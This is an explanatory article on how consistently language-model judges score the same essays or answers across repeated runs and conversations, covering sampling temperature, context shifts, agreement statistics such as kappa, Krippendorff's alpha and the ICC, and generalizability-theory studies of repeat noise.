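# Intra-Rater Reliability of Language Model Scores Across Conversations

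## What does it mean for a language model to be a consistent rater?

Intra-rater reliability is the degree to which a rater gives the same scores when scoring the same work more than once. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other psychological traits, where a familiar problem is the examiner who marks generously on Monday and strictly on Friday. It also applies to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Schools, companies and AI laboratories use these models to grade essays, review code, rate chatbot answers and score the outputs of other models. A language model used this way is called a judge, and each piece of work it scores is called an item.

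In a hypothetical case, a teacher pastes a student's essay and a marking guide into a new chat and asks a language model for a score from 1 to 10. The model gives the essay a 7. The teacher pastes exactly the same text into another new chat and gets an 8. The third attempt comes at the end of a long conversation in which the model has already marked ten other essays and failed nearly all of them, and the essay gets a 6.

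The essay, the guide and the model are the same throughout. The first two chats had identical input, so the gap between 7 and 8 must come from the way the model produces an answer. The 6 is harder to explain, because it could be the same chance variation or the ten harsh verdicts could have lowered the score. The verdicts could also have raised it, since a decent essay may look better after ten poor ones. Psychologists call a shift toward what came before "assimilation" and a shift away from it "contrast".

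The judge's context is everything in its input besides the item and the scoring instructions. The first two chats were fresh contexts, meaning new conversations containing only the instructions and one item.

### How a judge produces a score

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. When the next token is the score, the draw might be among "6", "7" and "8".

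A setting called temperature controls how spread out the probabilities are. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which l is a token's logit, T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_m e^{l_m/T}}$$

As T approaches zero, the token with the highest logit takes all the probability. As T grows very large, every token becomes equally likely. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge's probabilities for the essay are 20% for a 6, 50% for a 7 and 30% for an 8. The formula then gives these values at other temperatures:

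| Temperature | Score of 6 | Score of 7 | Score of 8 | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10.5% | 65.8% | 23.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 38% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 41.5% | 32.2% | 35% |

The scores in the top row are perfectly consistent in one sense, but the logits are the same in every row. At temperature 1 the model puts half its probability on scores other than 7, and lowering the temperature only hides this from anyone who looks at the scores alone.

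Some researchers use the probabilities directly instead of drawing a score at random. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), which used language models to score companies' climate disclosures, treats a single drawn token as a noisy measure and instead averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For the essay, that average is 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3, or 7.1. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) uses the same weighted sum. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to ratings from 0 to 5 and computes the variance as well as the mean, which shows how widely the probability is spread across the scores. For the essay, the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average, is 0.7 points.

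Reading the probabilities of the possible scores, instead of sampling one score, works best when the score is the first thing the model writes. Many judges write out their reasoning first, and the software samples every token of that reasoning too. If one run happens to produce "the argument is thin" early on, that phrase affects everything after it, including the probabilities for the score. Another run might open with praise. Reading the probabilities at the last step removes the randomness in drawing the score but not in the reasoning before it.

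The method also needs access that providers are withdrawing from some models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities. A request to Claude Haiku 5.5, released the following month, can fail if it sets a temperature, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. Anyone using GPT-6 Astra as a judge has to score an item many times to see how much its scores vary.

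Even where the temperature can be set to zero, the same request can produce different answers. Anthropic's documentation for programmers warns that results at temperature 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic". The AI company Thinking Machines traced the cause to the order in which computers add numbers, which matters because they round as they add. In an example from the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. Usually this doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can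 change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from that token.

### Agreement with itself, with other raters and with the truth

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, define a judge's intra-rater reliability, which they also call self-reliability, as its agreement with itself over several runs with the same prompt and settings. They contrast it with inter-rater reliability, which is agreement between different raters. Two judges can each be perfectly self-reliable and never agree with each other, as when one gives an essay 5 every time and the other gives it 8. The most likely reason for a gap like that is that the first judge is more severe and the second more lenient. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, defines severity as a systematic tendency to score low or high relative to some reference.

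Poor self-agreement limits how well a judge can agree with other raters. If a judge's scores for the same essay vary between 5 and 8, another rater can match them only by luck. A researcher who finds that a judge and a teacher disagree should therefore find out how often each gives the same essay different scores.

Validity, which is whether a score measures the quality it is meant to measure, is a separate matter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The thermometer is reliable but wrong. A judge that gives every essay a 7 would be just as repeatable, but useless. Reliability is necessary for validity, since a thermometer whose readings jump about at random can't be accurate in any useful sense. But stable scores are no evidence that a judge can tell good writing from bad.

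The terminology in this field is not settled, which causes some confusion. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" in its title for something close to validity as defined here, but it still measures this separately from consistency. Two judges score every response three times, and the paper reports both how often all three scores match and how well the scores agree with human ratings.

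### Repeat noise and context shift

Back to the essay that got 7, 8 and then 6. Variation among scores when the judge receives identical input is repeat noise. A change in the item's average score when only the context changes is a context shift. For any single score, the two combine like this:

score = average in a fresh context + context shift + repeat noise

Repeat noise raises some scores and lowers others, and over many runs it averages to zero. For k independent runs, the typical error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of k. With a standard deviation of 0.7, one score is typically off by 0.7 points, an average of 25 scores by 0.14, and an average of 100 by 0.07.

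Now suppose that the ten harsh verdicts change the judge's probabilities to 50% for a 6, 40% for a 7 and 10% for an 8. The average falls from 7.1 to 6.6, a context shift of minus half a point. The teacher's single 6 could not have revealed this shift, because the judge gives a 6 one time in five even in a fresh context. Twenty-five runs in each context would probably reveal it, since chance alone typically moves the difference between two such averages by only about 0.2 points. If the teacher ran all the repeats inside the harsh conversation, a thousand of them would give a very precise average of 6.6, but the teacher could not tell from those scores that the essay averages 7.1 elsewhere. As Stanford AIMS Lab puts it, "Bias is not noise", and averaging more runs does not remove a shift that is present in every run.

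In a test-retest study, researchers have the same items scored on two or more occasions and compare the results. This design can reveal a context shift only if the context differs between occasions. If the same ten harsh verdicts come first both times, the two sets of scores may match closely. If harsh verdicts come first on one occasion and generous ones on the other, the same judge may look unreliable. Both results are valid, but the first reflects only repeat noise, while the second reflects noise and context shift together.

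Averaging over different contexts sometimes helps. Judges that compare two answers often favor whichever they see first, and Stanford AIMS Lab recommends randomizing the order so that this preference cancels out. Cancellation depends on the shifts being equal and opposite, which is roughly true when two answers are swapped. It's much less obvious that ten harsh verdicts and ten generous ones would move a score by the same amount.

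A language model's output depends on its whole input, so a different conversation can change the score, and sometimes it should. A teacher who shows the judge ten marked essays as examples of the school's standard wants them to affect the score. The change is a problem when the context contains nothing relevant to the quality of the work. If the marking guide describes a fixed standard, the failures of ten other students are irrelevant to the eleventh, and a student who loses half a point because of them has a fair complaint. The term "context shift" covers both cases, because whether a change in score is an error depends on what the score is for.

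The later sections cover several kinds of context: earlier verdicts in the same conversation, other questions in the same prompt, earlier scores still in view, and users' remarks about themselves or their work. An earlier score in view is an example of an anchor, a number or label that may pull the new score toward itself.

### Where the comparison with human raters breaks down

Test-retest designs were made for people, who are hard to retest. An examiner who marks an essay twice in one afternoon may remember the first mark and repeat it, which makes the examiner look more consistent than they are. Researchers can wait a few weeks for the memory to fade, but by then the examiner may have had more training, grown tired, or read two hundred other essays, and some of the disagreement between the two marks will reflect a real change in the examiner.

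A model in a fresh context has no record of the first score, so researchers can run it a hundred times in an hour without one run affecting the next. They can also have the same judge score the same essay with and without the ten harsh verdicts in front of it, in either order. That is impossible with a human examiner, who can't choose to forget ten bad essays after reading them, so in this respect models are much better subjects for the experiment.

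However, the provider of a language model judge can change the model without the user noticing. Sunkavalli calls judges that run on a provider's servers "mutable instruments". How likely a change is depends partly on the model name the user enters. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each full model name refers to one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Some older short names instead point to the most recent snapshot of a version. OpenAI's chat-latest is meant to change, and the company replaced the model behind it in June, August and October 2026. Two scores given under that name a few months apart may therefore come from different models, in which case comparing them measures inter-rater reliability instead of intra-rater reliability.

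Fixed weights do not guarantee consistent scores either. Anthropic says that the systems around a model, including the software that samples tokens, can change under the same model name and occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept the model names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If a school was using either model to mark photographs of handwritten essays, the same essay could have received a different mark after the fix. Providers also retire models, and then nobody can use the provider's service to have the same model score old work again. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement from its own service on November 30, 2026.

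A long wait between scoring occasions helps with human raters but mostly does harm with models. Runs close together give the cleanest measure of repeat noise. Runs months apart are also useful, but for testing whether the service's behavior has changed.

A model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next when a program sends it only the instructions and the item, but consumer chat products can use earlier conversations. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that even a temporary chat can use existing memories, so the user has to choose "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message to prevent this. Anthropic's Claude can also search earlier chats, and users can turn this off. If a teacher tries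 the three-chat experiment with these features on, the ten harsh verdicts may carry over into the new chat with the essay.

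## How is a rater's agreement with itself calculated?

Every measure of self-agreement starts from a table with a row for each item and a column for each occasion on which the judge scored it. The measures differ in what they count as disagreement, so one of the two made-up examples below gets a perfect 1.00 on one measure and slightly less than zero on another.

In the first example, a judge gives four essays 8, 6, 5 and 3 out of 10 in fresh contexts, and 7, 5, 4 and 2 after a history of harsh verdicts. In the second, another judge scores 100 essays twice on a scale from 1 to 5. Ninety essays get a 4 both times, two get a 5 both times, four go from 4 to 5, and four go from 5 to 4.

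### Exact agreement and chance

Exact agreement is the share of repeated scores that match. If a judge scores an item R times and gives the score c on n_c of those runs, the share of matching pairs for that item is

$$A = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{R(R-1)}$$

and the researcher averages this over all items. Some papers instead report how often all the runs match, which is a stricter test and gets harder to pass with every run added. For the hypothetical essay that gets a 6, 7 or 8, two runs at temperature 1 agree 38% of the time, but three runs all agree only 16% of the time. A reader comparing two studies needs to know which version each one used.

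Exact agreement is misleading in both examples. It is 0% for the four essays because the judge lowered every score by exactly one point, though it kept the essays in the same order. It is 92% for the hundred essays, but the judge gave a 4 to 94 of them on each occasion, so even two unrelated sets of scores would match 0.94² + 0.06², or 88.7%, of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement p_o and the agreement expected by chance p_e, and gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieved:

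$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the judge that nearly always gives a 4, kappa is (0.920 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29. A kappa of 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

In its basic form, kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as no closer than a 2 and an 8. Krippendorff's alpha is more general, and Stanford AIMS Lab recommends it for messy data because it works with any number of runs and with missing scores. Missing scores are common with language models, since some replies contain no score that a program can read. The formula is

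$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the average disagreement between two scores of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole table. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With the nominal version, every mismatch counts as 1. With the interval version, a mismatch counts as the squared difference between the scores.

Each of the four essays got two scores that differ by 1, so D_o is 1 for both the interval and nominal versions of alpha. Two scores picked at random from the eight in the table have an average squared difference of 8, which gives an interval alpha of 1 − 1/8, or 0.88. The nominal alpha is −0.04, because no essay got the same score twice, while two scores picked at random would occasionally match. A paper that reports an alpha for numerical scores therefore needs to say which version it used.

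### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the usual measure for numerical scores. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here the variance of interest comes from real differences between essays, and variance from any other source is unwanted.

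There are several versions of the ICC, and two of them matter for a judge scoring items on repeated occasions. The consistency version leaves out any shift that affects all items equally, and the absolute-agreement version counts such a shift as error. With n items and k occasions, the formulas are

$$ICC_{consistency} = \frac{MS_{items} - MS_{error}}{MS_{items} + (k-1)MS_{error}}$$

$$ICC_{agreement} = \frac{MS_{items} - MS_{error}}{MS_{items} + (k-1)MS_{error} + \frac{k}{n}(MS_{occasions} - MS_{error})}$$

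Each MS is a "mean square", a measure of how far a set of averages or leftover differences spreads out. The four essays have average scores of 7.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 2.5, around an overall average of 5. The calculation goes like this:

- MS_items is 2 × (2.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 2.5²) / 3, or 8.67. The 2 is the number of occasions and the 3 is one less than the number of essays.
- MS_occasions is 4 × (0.5² + 0.5²) / 1, or 2, because the two occasions average 5.5 and 4.5.
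- MS_error is 0, because every essay fell by exactly one point and nothing is left to explain.

The consistency ICC is therefore 8.67 / 8.67, or 1.00. The absolute-agreement ICC is 8.67 / (8.67 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.90.

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is also 1.00, and it is an even less strict measure than the consistency ICC. If the second set of scores had been half the first, the Pearson correlation would still be 1.00, while the consistency ICC would drop to 0.80.

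Now suppose the pass mark is 5. Three essays pass in fresh contexts, but only two pass after the harsh verdicts, because the third essay's score drops from 5 to 4. That essay now fails even though the correlation between the two sets of scores is 1.00. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate faces, makes the same distinction: consistency is enough for picking the highest-rated faces, but selecting faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement.

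Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, recommend the absolute-agreement version of the ICC for test-retest studies. A test-retest study assumes that the thing being measured has stayed the same, so if all the scores go down, something is wrong with the measurement. Their paper is about questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health, but the argument also applies when a language model scores the same essay in two conversations, because the essay hasn't changed. Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both the absolute-agreement and the consistency ICC, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of a systematic shift between occasions. For a judge tested in two contexts, comparing them is an easy way to spot a context shift that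 affects all items alike.

Even the absolute-agreement ICC of 0.90 seems high for a judge that took a full point off every essay, since values above 0.8 or 0.9 often count as good or excellent. It is this high because the four essays' scores differ so much that one point is small by comparison. If the judge had scored four similar essays 6, 6, 5 and 5 the first time and 5, 5, 4 and 4 the second, the shift would be the same, but the ICC would fall to 0.40, and two essays that passed the first time would fail the second.

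### Error in points

The standard error of measurement avoids this problem by giving the typical error in points on the scale. If σ_X is the standard deviation of the scores and ρ is the reliability coefficient, then

$$SEM = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

For the original four essays, the mean squares give a variance of 4.33 between essays and 0.50 between occasions. This makes σ_X the square root of 4.83, or 2.2 points, and the standard error 0.71 points. The standard error is the same for the four similar essays, although the ICC falls from 0.90 for the original set to 0.40 for the similar one.

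The standard error depends on which coefficient is used to calculate it, though. The consistency ICC of 1.00 gives an error of zero, even though the judge failed an essay it had previously passed. People also tend to read a standard error as a margin on both sides of a score, which would be wrong here because all four scores went down. A standard error describes random variation between repeated ratings well, but for a context shift it is better to report the size and direction of the shift.

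| Measure | Four essays, all one point lower after harsh verdicts | 100 essays, nearly all given a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 92% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, nominal | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Standard error of measurement | 0.71 points | 0.20 points |

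In the right-hand column, the judge that nearly always gives a 4 has a tiny error in points but a poor ICC. It may be unable to tell good essays from bad ones, or the 100 essays may be about equally good, in which case similar scores are appropriate. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so someone has to give the judge essays of clearly different quality and see whether it still gives them all a 4.

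A single standard error also covers the whole scale, but a judge may be more consistent at some score levels than at others. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, points out that American testing standards call for separate standard errors at several score levels unless there is evidence that the error is constant. Two judges with the same overall standard error could differ a lot in consistency near the pass mark, where students would notice.

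### When the coefficient describes the items

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how much the choice of items can change a coefficient. The study used KR-20, which measures how well the lines of a yes-or-no checklist agree with each other. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims that the answer might or might not contain, and so knew the correct verdict on every line. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers, and 180 of its replies were complete enough to use.

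The model got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, and its KR-20 was 0.5223. Zhu then calculated KR-20 on the correct verdicts and got 0.5231. Someone who saw only the model's 0.52 might have concluded that it was a mediocre judge, even though a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

In a simulation, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 when the answers were all about equally good to 0.68 when they differed widely. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20% but the answers also varied more in quality, KR-20 barely changed, going from 0.45 to 0.46.

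The ICC and Krippendorff's alpha compare error with the spread of the items, so their values depend on which items are scored. KR-20 has the same weakness, though it does not measure self-agreement because it needs only one score per answer. Two judges' coefficients are therefore comparable only if both judges scored the same items, and a cut-off such as "0.7 is acceptable" means little unless the report also gives the spread of the scores.

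### Generalizability theory

The ICC for two occasions can show that scores moved between them. It can't show how much of the movement came from the different conversation and how much would have happened anyway. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variance among several sources at once. For a judge that scores every essay several times in each of several contexts, it treats each score as a sum:

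score = overall average + essay + context + essay-by-context + repeat noise

The essay term is how much better or worse than average the essay is. The context term is the part of a context shift that affects every essay equally, for example if harsh verdicts lower every score by half a point. The essay-by-context term is the part that differs between essays, for example if harsh verdicts lower a borderline essay's score but not an excellent one's.

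In a G-study, the researcher estimates a variance for each term. The judge has to score each essay at least twice in each context so that the researcher can separate the essay-by-context term from repeat noise. With only one score, the researcher cannot distinguish a real interaction from luck, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains for the equivalent case of models answering test questions.

The next step, called a D-study, uses these variances to predict how reliable an average score would be under other designs. Suppose the judge scores each essay n_r times in each of n_c contexts. The dependability coefficient, written with the Greek letter phi, is

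$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{essay}}{\sigma^2_{essay} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{context} + \sigma^2_{essay \times context}}{n_c} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{noise}}{n_c\,n_r}}$$

The generalizability coefficient, G, is a related figure that leaves out the context variance. G is the right choice for ranking essays that all went through the same contexts, because a shift that affects them all equally doesn't change the ranking. Φ is the right choice for pass marks, and for rankings when each essay has its own context, as when a teacher marks thirty essays in one long conversation and each comes after a different set of earlier verdicts.

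In an illustrative case, the variances are 1.00 for essays, 0.10 for contexts, 0.20 for essay-by-context and 0.30 for repeat noise. One score per essay then has a dependability of 1.00 / 1.60, or 0.63. The table gives other designs.

| Design | Scores per essay | Φ | G | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 1 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Ten repeats in one context | 10 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
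| Two repeats in each of five contexts | 10 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| One score in each of ten contexts | 10 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited repeats in one context | no limit | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Ten repeats in one context reduce the noise variance from 0.30 to 0.03 but leave the 0.30 from the two context terms unchanged. Spreading the same ten scores over five contexts also divides the context variance by five, to 0.06, so it works better than even unlimited repeats in a single context.

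Repeated scoring in one context would not reveal the problem, because the essay-by-context effect is the same on every run and looks like a real difference between essays. The correlation between repeats would be (1.00 + 0.20) / (1.00 + 0.20 + 0.30), or 0.80. This is a good measure of repeat noise, but 0.63 is the relevant figure for a student whose essay could have been scored in any of the contexts.

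A version of Φ for pass marks compares how far the items' long-run scores lie from the pass mark with how far their observed scores do. Its value is between 0 and 1, but it is not the share of correct pass-or-fail decisions. In Zhu's data, with a pass mark of six checklist claims out of ten, the judge made the correct decision 90% of the time, while the coefficient was 0.52. For the perfect judge, it was 0.54.

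### Which contexts count as interchangeable?

Treating contexts as a source of error assumes that an essay should get the same score in every context. No formula can establish this, so before collecting any scores, the researcher has to decide whether to assume it. The reliability figure depends heavily on that decision.

Researchers already face this choice when they vary the wording of the scoring instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, counts two prompts as interchangeable only if they have the same task or marking guide, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers in language assessment, suggests having two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent. Adding a new criterion to the instructions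 creates a different test, so the scores can be expected to change. Wordings that are almost identical, on the other hand, make the judge look more consistent than it is.

The same reasoning applies to conversations. Under a fixed marking standard, different sets of earlier essays are interchangeable. Marked examples are meant to affect the score, so a study that mixed conversations containing them with empty conversations would raise the context variance and make the judge look unreliable for following the examples. A study that compared five histories of harsh verdicts, identical except for the students' names, would find almost no context variance, but it would not measure the effect of a generous history.

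Some cases are harder to decide. For example, a user who mentions that the writer is nine years old may be telling the judge which standard to apply, or may just be hoping for a kinder mark. Two sensible researchers could disagree about this and get different reliability figures from the same scores. The best they can do is list their contexts and publish a figure for each set of contexts.

Always using the same context is also a legitimate way to avoid the question. If a school has a program send every essay to the judge in a fresh context, context isn't a source of error for that school, and the relevant figure is the agreement between repeats in fresh contexts. That figure applies only to scores from that setup. In the theory's terms, the school has made context "fixed" instead of "random". Kishore's tutorial gives an example with models in place of contexts. Averaging over four prompts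 and three models gives a G of 0.93 if the three models represent all capable models, and 0.98 if the researcher is interested only in those three.

A handful of contexts also gives a very poor estimate of how much contexts vary in general. With three models, Kishore's estimate of the variance in model severity is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. For four prompt wordings, the estimate is 0.053, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings. Comparing two contexts can show that a particular harsh history lowers scores, but two are far too few to estimate Φ reliably.

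### Variances from simulated and real scores

Kishore's tutorial works through an example with simulated data, in which 120 learners of English each write to a professor to request more time on an assignment. Three models score every request from 0 to 5, five times with each of four wordings of the marking guide, for 7,200 scores in total. Kishore chose the variances and generated the scores from them, so the example shows how the method works but is not evidence about how language models behave.

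With one prompt and one model, the five runs agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. Once prompts and models counted as sources of error, a single score had a G of 0.74 and a Φ of 0.67. Running the same prompt and model five times raised G only to 0.78. Four scores from two prompts and two models raised G to 0.88 and cost less.

For real scores, Sunkavalli had twelve models score the same 977 Brazilian essays three times each. The two sets of variances look like this, as shares of the total:

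| Source of variance | Kishore (simulated) | Sunkavalli (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the items, including essay topic | 67.5% | 60.2% |
| Some models more severe than others | 4.8% | 16.7% |
| Models disagreeing about particular items | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Models disagreeing about essay topics | no such term | 1.0% |
| Prompt wording, with its interactions | 11.5% | no such term |
| Repeat noise | 6.7% | 7.8% |

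In the real data, repeat noise is about half the size of either main kind of disagreement between models. So a study that runs one judge several times and reports high agreement has checked one of the smaller sources of error. However, most of the other variance here is disagreement between different judges, which inter-rater reliability measures. A school that uses one judge still has to worry about whether that judge is too severe, but it doesn't plan to average over twelve models. Neither analysis has a term for the conversation before the item, so neither gives a real value for the context variances invented for the projections above.

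*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared human and AI raters on writing tasks from the Advanced Placement Chinese exam. Thirty students each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human raters and seven models scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. With two raters and two tasks of each type, the generalizability coefficient (G) was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the models.

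The variances for the stories show where the difference comes from:

| Source of variance, stories only | Human raters | AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| Student-by-task | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| Rater severity | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| Student-by-rater | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| Student-by-task-by-rater, plus everything unexplained | 0.068 | 0.311 |

The models were more alike than the humans in overall severity. They did worse because they disagreed about which students had done well on which story, and the last row is more than four times as large for them. That row is also the hardest to interpret because it mixes disagreement between models with each model's own repeat noise, and the study reports no repeated runs that would separate the two. The study's G of 0.71 therefore measures how well different models agree, and is little evidence of whether any of them agrees with itself.

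The study also shows how much reliability depends on what the researcher holds fixed. For one AI rater and one story, the reliability is 0.39 if the score is meant to measure how well the student writes stories in general. If it is meant to measure only performance on that story, the student-by-task variance counts as signal instead of error, and the reliability of the same scores rises to 0.54. The figures for human raters are 0.57 and 0.75.

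These estimates are rough because they come from only thirty students, and the models, which ranged from ChatGPT-3.5 to o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Gui's review of similar research suggests that the human advantage was already disappearing. One study of 30 English essays by Chinese college students found ChatGPT 3.5 less reliable than four teachers and version 4 more reliable, and another found the same pattern with two DeepSeek models. A larger study of 4,315 essays found that language models were adequate for ranking essays (the kind of reliability G measures) but less reliable for judging them against an absolute standard (the kind Φ measures).

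Percentages from these studies are easy to compare wrongly because they can measure different things. Messing analyzed how three judges rated 141 chatbot responses for safety. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating of the whole set, disagreement about particular responses for 16.7%, and repeat noise for less than 0.5%. Noise in single ratings mostly cancels out in such an average, so the last figure does not show that Messing found less noise than Sunkavalli did. For a single response, Messing found that repeat noise was large.

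## How much do scores vary when the input is identical?

Some judges are much more consistent than others when the input is identical. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 make the same comparisons ten times, and any two runs disagreed on only 0.13% of them. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran Llama 3.1 three times and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 between runs, which is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Part of this gap comes from different tasks, temperatures and ways of counting disagreement, but judges also differ widely when they score the same items under the same settings.

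### Repeated verdicts with sampling on

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested three open models at a temperature of 0.6: Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, Qwen3-32B, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model. They ran each model on three benchmarks three times. On SummaC, the model judged whether a summary was factually consistent with the news article it summarized. On MT-Bench, it compared two chatbots' answers to the same questions and chose a winner or declared a tie. On SummEval, it scored summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

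These are the alphas for the first two benchmarks:

| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Only Qwen 3 on SummaC came close to an alpha of 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. On MT-Bench, even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Adding ten worked examples to the SummaC prompt, asking the judge to reason step by step, or doing both changed every alpha by less than 0.02.

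On SummEval, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 had good intra-rater reliability on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges had poor reliability on fluency. The fluency result may partly reflect a narrow spread of quality, if nearly all the summaries are grammatical.

These benchmarks contain no repeated ratings by the same person, so it is hard to say whether people would be more consistent. Different people rating the same MT-Bench conversations had an alpha of 0.48. Qwen 3's alpha with itself was higher, at 0.56, but raters normally agree with themselves more than with each other, so this is weak evidence in its favor.

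*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used far fewer items and far more repeats. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict on that question. Some of these differences probably came from answer order rather than repeat noise, because Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between runs, and a judge that favors whichever answer comes first would change its verdict when the order changed.

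### Repeated numerical scores

Yagubyan also had the judges score each answer from 1 to 10, again 50 times. Each answer was scored separately, so order could not matter. The standard deviation of repeated scores for the same answer was about 0.6 points. If one answer gets a single score of 8 and another gets a single 9, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan describes these values as poor to moderate, but they are low partly because Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of answers of similar, high quality, and the average score was above 9. If the answers had differed in quality with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given an intraclass correlation of about 0.92.

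Essay scores were somewhat steadier in Sunkavalli's audit of twelve models, which ran at a temperature of 0.7. The Brazilian essays were scored from 0 to 1000 by adding up five criteria, each scored in steps of 40. Repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, or roughly one step on one criterion. Nine of the twelve models reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single score per essay, and the other three needed two. This measure counts only variation between repeats as error, so a model that always scores essays 150 points too low can still have perfect dependability.

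### Close calls and the number of repeats

An average rate of disagreement can misrepresent individual items. In Yagubyan's data, the average was 13.6%, but on half of the questions GPT-4o-mini departed from its most common verdict 4% of the time or less. On the worst question, GPT-4.1-mini did so 56% of the time. A rate above 50% was possible because the model could also declare a tie.

Ayyagari found a similar pattern with many more items. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 5,000 comparisons from the benchmark Arena-Hard ten times each, and 87.5% of them got the same verdict every time. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, which makes the overall rate 4.9%. The four judges in the study differed mainly in how many items had verdicts that changed between runs. On those items, two runs disagreed 34% to 40% of the time for every judge.

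Most of the unstable items are probably close calls, but an unclear task can also make scores vary. MT-Bench questions come in pairs, and the second often refers back to the first, for example by asking for a revision. Ayyagari showed the judges each second question without the first, and Gemini's repeated scores varied about twice as much on these as on the first questions.

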